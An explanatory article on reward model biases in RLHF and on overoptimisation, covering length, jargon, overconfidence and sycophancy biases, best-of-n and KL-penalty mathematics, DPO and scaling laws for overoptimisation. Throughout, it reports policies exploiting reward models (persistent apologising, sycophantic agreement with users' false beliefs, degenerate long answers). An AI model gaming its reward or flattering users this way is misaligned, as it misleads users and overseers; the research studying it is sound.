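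Both kinds of error probably contributed. The labels contained a mild preference for longer answers, and fitting the reward model to them made that preference strong. But part of the mild preference was surely justified, because a longer answer can contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats some of the correlation between length and reward as irreducible for this reason. It also cites evidence that, in a reward model with no correction for length, scores rise little beyond roughly 100 tokens. That would be consistent with a model that rewards information, since extra words add progressively less of it, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation is justified.

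Developers have since selected their training data to counter length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. For school maths problems, the researchers produced a concise correct solution, an incorrect solution of similar length, and a correct solution padded to about 480 words, nearly three times the length of the concise one. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or padded.

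All five models failed this test. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, yet it usually preferred a padded correct solution to an incorrect one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Outside maths, on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the leading Skywork model's scores rose somewhat with length, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model.

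Nobody asked people to judge the maths solutions, so the experiment can't measure labelling error directly. But a rater who had checked the arithmetic would be unlikely to choose a wrong solution because it was shorter. The reversal towards shorter solutions looks like modelling error that the developers introduced while trying to remove a bias towards longer ones.

### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

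List formatting is the clearest case of a preference that comes from people. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in only about 15%, the lowest rate for any feature tested. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Whether this counts as labelling error depends on what the developers want. A list may be easier to read, but it can break up an argument that needs connected prose.

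Reward models' bias towards jargon is a modelling error that arises from a harmless pattern in the data. In the training sample, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. When jargon was the main difference between answers, people favoured it less than the annotators had. The reward models favoured it far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This is probably because technical terms often accompany expert content in ordinary answers, and the models learned to reward the terms themselves.

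The same is probably true of vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it mostly on research questions about language technology, where they considered vague answers plainly worse. The reward models again contradicted the majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements gain an advantage in training because they are harder to prove false. If so, labelling error could have contributed, since raters would have missed faults in vague answers that they would have caught in specific ones. But the people in the test favoured vague answers much less than the models did, so most of the problem seems to come from how the models fit their training data.

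Averaged across all five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Noise in people's votes would weaken a correlation but wouldn't by itself reverse it, so these averages are good evidence of modelling error. But three votes per pair is still a noisy standard, and all the prompts were single questions in English.

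### Admitting uncertainty

Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. A useful reward model should still prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when only the correct answer has this opening, but in that case the accuracy of the five models tested fell by 22.6% on average. If an answer is wrong, a useful model should prefer a version that admits doubt, but all five preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones.

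The researchers also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence mainly on questions they could answer correctly. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the worst, so a policy would learn little from these models about when to express doubt.

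The source of this bias is unclear. Raters may find confident answers more convincing, which would be labelling error. Or hesitant answers may be wrong more often in the training data, so that a network that can't check the facts learns to penalise hesitation itself. Fein and colleagues compared the models with their own standard, not with people's choices, and their results fit either explanation.

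### Agreement and flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues present evidence that raters favour agreement. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model but gives each named feature a single weight. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

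No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points when the others were held constant. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The result suggests that raters are a source of sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often they erred, because users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. The regression also can't account for differences between answers if GPT-4 wasn't asked to label those differences or labelled them badly.

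In a controlled test, Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery and agreement to answers, and people preferred the flattering version only about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, although they often disagreed with people about which answers were better. Commercial chat models acting as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Datasets such as Skywork's may share this bias, because language models supply many of their labels.

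*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem with labels from a language model. Gemma, Google's open language model, was instructed to choose between answers according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours was then fitted to Gemma's choices, and it gave sycophancy a positive weight. A weight fitted to choices can't show whether Gemma favoured sycophancy itself, despite its instructions, or something else that accompanied it.

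People react more strongly when the flattery is about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 chat models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. They still sided with the writer 51% of the time, on average, on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

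The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The replies either endorsed the participant's behaviour or criticised it.

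Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Yet these replies seem to have been worse for them. In the live chats, participants who received them became about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

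This is strong evidence that users can mislabel replies when they rate their own conversations, because they mark a reply as better even when it distorts their judgement. It is weaker evidence about contractors, who usually compare two answers to a stranger's prompt. That difference may explain why the raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were largely indifferent to flattery. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral reply, so they don't show whether participants were drawn to endorsement or put off by criticism.

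Current reward models favour agreement with the user even when the facts are clear. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. An ideal model would choose the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
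| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar pattern with longer answers. For each prompt in which a user stated a misconception, it compared 64 sampled answers that agreed with the user to 64 that corrected the misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so a policy would often be rewarded for repeating the user's mistake.

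Labelling error probably explains part of this, given what people are known to prefer, but it can't explain all of it. The three Skywork models in the table share a training pipeline, yet their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%. Those differences must come from how each reward model fit the data, including the size and type of the language model it was built on.

Agreement is also hard to separate from length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a detector trained to recognise exploitation of one of these biases also recognised exploitation of the other. A policy trained to exploit only one bias came to exploit both. If the network represents the two features in nearly the same way, a separate estimate for each is less informative than it seems.

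### The pretrained model underneath

Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it is built on. Brian Christian and his co-authors found evidence of this in 2025 by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading open reward models, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

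Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They took words from a dictionary that psychologists had developed to measure concern with agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). The reward models ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst.

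When scoring answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that merely found certain words more likely would favour them in answer to either question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They are relative differences between the families, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both families among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole shared vocabulary, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama.

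To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so the difference existed before either company tuned its model.

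The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Reversing this calculation gives the reward that would turn one model's probabilities into another's. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the reward that would turn Gemma's probabilities into Llama's is log(q/p), up to scaling and a constant.

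This raw measure gives too much weight to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 60% scores only 1.8. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of p and q, which reduces the rare token's score to almost zero and the common token's to about 0.63. By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished the small Llama model from the small Gemma model, and "Love" came last except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

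Preference data reduced the difference between reward models built on different base models but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first 40% of training, then stayed about the same. On another dataset, they tested between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons and found that it took about 100,000 to largely overcome the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close that gap.

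The number of comparisons is only part of the explanation, because two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 of them. Their training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's leanings too.

When two reward models trained on identical comparisons differ, the raters can't be the cause. At least one model must depart from what the raters would have chosen, which is a form of modelling error. This doesn't show which model is at fault, or that "Freedom" is a worse answer than "Love". The comparisons probably contained little information about such questions, so each network relied largely on what it had learned in pretraining. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the 2025 study found similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers several tokens long.

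## What happens when a policy is trained to raise the score

A reward model's errors do no harm until developers use its scores to select answers. They mainly do this either by keeping only the highest-scoring answers from an unchanged policy or by using the scores to train the policy. Both methods make high-scoring answers more common, including answers whose scores are too high.

### Best-of-n

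In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but answering each prompt takes about n times as much computation.

In best-of-n sampling, only the rank of an answer's score matters. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is chosen if the other n − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(n−1), and it has n chances to be drawn. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by about n·U^(n−1) if ties are rare. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become about 16 times as likely, while an answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

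The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log U. A winner's U is the largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a large n moves the output distribution only moderately.

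*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, because ties make the true divergence smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives small examples in which the exact divergence levels off as n grows while the formula keeps rising. For instance, if the starting policy gives the top-scoring answer a probability of 1 in 50, the divergence cannot exceed log 50, or about 3.9. Long answers rarely tie, so the formula is usually close for them.

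### One update in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself in small steps. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a typical update that uses a simpler algorithm related to PPO. In their chatbot experiments, the policy first writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the reward model scores every answer.

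The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers to a prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The subtraction also cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which comparisons between its answers can't determine.

Next, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. It stops counting gains from changing an answer's probability once the change exceeds a set proportion, such as 20%, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. A KL penalty limits the total movement away from the starting policy. The updated policy then writes the next batch of answers.

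Training can make a rare answer common if the reward model overrates it. An answer with a probability of 2% appears in about 15% of groups of eight sampled answers. Whenever it appears, it gets a large advantage, so it becomes slightly more likely and appears more often in later batches.

### The policy that training aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

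mean of r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) is the proxy reward for answer y. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation. (Many papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

If π could be any distribution at all, the best choice for each prompt would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

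where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into (1/β) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Real training only approximates this solution. A network can't set the probability of each answer separately, and developers often stop training before it converges. But the formula shows how sensitive the result is to the score. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 4.

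### How a rare answer takes over

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. A is good, with a true quality of 1, and B is mediocre, with a true quality of 0. Each has a starting probability of 0.49. C is bad, with a true quality of −2, but its starting probability is only 0.02. The reward model scores A and B correctly at 1 and 0, but it gives C a score of 2. The ideal solution then produces these results:

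| β | Share of A | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | 8% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 70% | 21% | 1.12 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 31% | 69% | 1.68 | −1.06 | 2.26 |

At first, training does what the developers want. A gains share from B, and true quality rises slightly, peaking near β = 0.8. After that, C's growth costs more than the decline of B is worth. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. (Researchers have measured such curves of true quality in real models.)

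An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. In pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, C appears only 7.5% of the time, so the reward model ranks 92.5% of the pairs correctly. That is far better than the 70% or so that real reward models achieve on people's choices. But in pairs of different answers drawn from the policy trained at β = 4, it ranks fewer than 1% correctly, because nearly all of them contain C.

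C overtakes A once β exceeds about 3.2. Rarity gives little protection, because this threshold depends on the logarithm of C's starting probability. If C were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would rise only to about 10.

With best-of-n, true quality also rises and then falls. It peaks at 0.71 with n = 4 and drops to −1.18 with n = 64, when C is chosen 73% of the time. The peak is higher than in the table because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can't multiply an answer's probability by more than n, no matter how much the reward model overrates that answer. With a different pattern of errors, best-of-n could have the lower peak.

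Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the same exponential formula to study the economics of RLHF. He finds that training improves welfare when the reward matches true quality and people's objectives stay fixed, and that it can amplify errors when the reward is wrong. He also finds that, even without any error, a policy concentrated on one weighting of people's goals is less useful to anyone who would weight them differently.

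### Which behaviours become more common

The example has only three answers, but the same reasoning covers any behaviour in any number of answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia prove a general rule for the ideal solution. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. Training changes the share of answers with that behaviour by

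Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over answers from the starting policy. The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(β·r) than answers that don't. For answer C at β = 4, the formula gives an increase of about 67 percentage points, from 2% to 69%.

When optimisation is weak, exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, so comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough. As optimisation gets stronger, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every answer agreeing with a user's mistake scores 1, while 95% of the answers correcting it score 0 and 5% score 3. The corrections average only 0.15, so weak optimisation makes agreement more common. But once β passes about 1.35, the few high-scoring corrections carry enough weight to make agreement less common than before training. A developer therefore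 can't assume that a trend seen early in training, good or bad, will continue.

Shapira and colleagues also note that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting share, and infer that a policy confident in its own knowledge will barely change. This inference holds only when the difference in scores is small. For C, p(1 − p) is about 0.02, but C still came to dominate.

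The rule for best-of-n has the same form. The share of answers with the behaviour changes by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

so a behaviour spreads if it is overrepresented among the highest-ranked answers. This version describes the sampling procedure exactly if there are no ties, and it doesn't assume that training has reached an ideal solution.

### From the raters' bias to the policy's

Optimisation amplifies differences in reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace back to the raters. They consider pairs of answers to a prompt in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in each pair, then average across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices and the data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting. A positive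 average therefore means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy on that prompt.

The fitted reward can favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because that answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 in the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which average to −0.09, so the fitted reward is slightly higher on average for the correcting answers.

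The conclusion still holds when the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, if the raters' bias is large relative to the misfit, but this guarantee is fairly weak. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of three percentage points could cancel a bias of up to 0.33 in log-odds, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement 58% of the time.

The paper suggests that raters might favour agreement because they like answers that seem supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users do when they rate their own chats. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and don't test it.

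Their experiments tested whether reward gaps predict the effect of optimisation. Reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters favoured agreement on a similar share of false-belief prompts, the 30–40% mentioned earlier. The researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward model gave a higher average score to agreement or to correction. They then drew n answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and kept the one with the highest score. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts.

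They also found that a version of the Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This is weaker evidence, because it compares a single pair of models and many things can change during training. A language model wrote the agreeing answers under an instruction to support the user and the corrections under an instruction to be accurate, so the reward gaps might partly reflect a warmer tone or a difference in length, which the researchers didn't control for.

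### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues then ask for the smallest change that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ideal solution. They prove that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

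λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β·r) over agreeing answers from the starting policy, and m₀ is the same average over the others.

If C is the agreeing answer in the three-answer example, the penalty at β = 4 is about 1.17. This lowers C's reward from 2 to 0.83, and C's share stays at 2% after training. A's share rises to 96%, and mean true quality reaches 0.92 instead of −1.06. The penalty prevents training from increasing C's share, but it doesn't correct the reward model, which still ranks C above the mediocre answer B.

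Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so the paper derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This holds agreement constant on average but can let it rise on some prompts. Both versions need a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs. Real answers often endorse a view through selective framing, which is hard to detect, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes as well. The researchers didn't train a policy with their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

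### Exploitation in real training runs

Huang and colleagues describe a run in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, its rewards became inflated, and training collapsed. Apologies are easy to exploit because a policy can add one to an answer on any subject. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often training fails in this way.

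In a separate test, the same researchers hand-picked a policy's answers to 100 prompts, taking eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones for each prompt. They compared the policy's internal activations for these answers. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The activations therefore contain some information about which answers exploit the reward model, even though the score doesn't distinguish them.

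A policy can also keep a simple verbal habit throughout a conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policies that often began their replies with "Okay". The researchers then had the policy write up to four replies to a patient played by another language model, and rewarded it with the average score of those replies. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, with any repeated openings. The reward model was still easy to exploit, and the policy used the same patterns as it had in single replies.

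The best test of the claim that rare answers cause the damage comes from a setting without human judgements. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model supplies the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student occasionally wrote extremely long, repetitive answers before training, and that the teacher gave them high rewards. Training made these answers common, and the student collapsed. The student recovered when such answers were excluded from the updates, and a student that started from a cleaner distribution avoided the collapse. This is good evidence that the rare answers caused the collapse in that setting. The same should hold for a reward model trained on human judgements, since the policy update uses the reward in the same way whatever its source.

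### Training directly on comparisons

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known way of doing so in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO. Their method starts from the formula for the ideal policy, solved for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z].

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The difference between two answers' rewards then depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

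−log σ( (1/β) · [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))] ).

Every quantity in this expression comes from the policy or its starting point. Developers can therefore train the policy on recorded comparisons as they would train a reward model, without sampling new answers or running a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give the Reno and Los Angeles answers, and 73% of raters prefer Reno. The fitted difference in reward is then 1. At β = 1, DPO would train the policy to give the Reno answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 4, it would train the policy to give that answer 98% of the time. If the same share of raters had mistakenly preferred the Los Angeles answer, DPO would amplify their error just as strongly.

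The method therefore still relies on a reward, although no separate network produces it. For any policy trained this way, (1/β) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is a reward that the policy maximises under the KL penalty. (The comparison of Llama and Gemma by Christian and colleagues uses the same reversal.) This implied reward can contain labelling error, because it comes from the same human choices. It can also contain modelling error, because the network must extrapolate from the recorded comparisons to all other answers.

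Standard DPO doesn't sample answers during training, so the policy can't repeatedly discover and reinforce an overrated answer as it can in reinforcement learning. But the loss puts no direct limit on the probability of answers that never appear in a comparison. In the three-answer example, suppose the data compare only A and B, and 73% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7154, 0.2646 and 0.02 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.073, 0.027 and 0.90, because both make A 2.7 times as likely as B and the loss depends only on that ratio. The second policy implies a reward for C that is 5.7 points higher than A's, although no rater saw C. Which of the two policies training produces depends on how the network generalises.

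The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such failures occur in practice. As DPO moves a policy further from its starting point, the implied reward can depart significantly from what people want. The policy then concentrates on a narrow set of "safe" answers that are of little use, rather than the long or flattering answers that exploit a separate reward model. In both cases, the training objective improves while the answers get worse.

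## How far true quality rises before it falls

Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where true quality begins to fall. It differs from overfitting because an overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as the ones it was trained on, as Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*. The fault lies in the proxy, so checking the policy's proxy score on new prompts doesn't reveal it.

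### Early sightings

In the 2017 Pong runs, a policy whose reward model had learned only from early comparisons sometimes ended up rallying forever. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the policy reaching new situations as it improved. The early clips didn't contain these situations, so the reward model had little relevant data for scoring them. They concluded that people should keep judging clips while the policy trains.

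Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games. In most runs a program answered the comparisons according to the game's real score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. They reported reward hacking when the reward model was frozen, meaning it received no new comparisons while a policy trained against it. Even with new comparisons, policies trained on the learned reward in the game Private Eye did much worse than policies that only imitated an expert player. The exception was a version in which the reward model also learned from automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's play above the policy's.

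In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured this rise and fall with human labellers. They optimised policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked the labellers to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

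### A reward model in place of people

Each point on a curve of true quality requires new human judgements, and telling two nearby points apart requires many. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these judgements by using a second reward model instead of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called it the gold model, and defined true quality as its score.

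The experiment then followed the usual pipeline. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The software always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held back 10,000 of these for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the researchers left them out.)

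Next, they optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. They recorded the gold score throughout but never gave it to the policy. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

Labelling error can't occur in this design, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Any fall in true quality must therefore come from modelling error.

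The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall irregularly as the number of sampled answers grows. One example used a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model.

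### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted average true quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fit the results well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true quality, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty). Roughly, α measures how much quality each unit of distance would add if nothing went wrong, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain.

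True quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain there is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

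Suppose β is 0.2 for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, while α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| KL divergence | n needed for best-of-n | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
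| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n goes only slightly past its peak before drawing more answers becomes impractical. Nobody will draw 200 billion answers to a prompt, but a developer using reinforcement learning can reach a KL divergence of 403 by letting the run continue.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fit the data, not because they follow from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning must fail near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the new formula was much worse at predicting later results.

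However, the best-of-n formula accurately predicted gold scores beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is sixty times as many draws, but d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test covers a modest stretch of the curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and predicted the rest. That is weaker evidence, because they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula.

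They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted poorly. Their results therefore predict the policy's true quality but not its proxy score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held constant, the constants for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small reduction in β can change it substantially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to about 106 and raise its height by a quarter.

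More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that new comparisons helped more than extra passes through the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where pure guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

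Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. They didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although the researchers mention that other internal OpenAI experiments had suggested otherwise. The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally hard to exploit, whether they reached that loss through size or data, and found weak support for this.

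A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This similarity is surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small.

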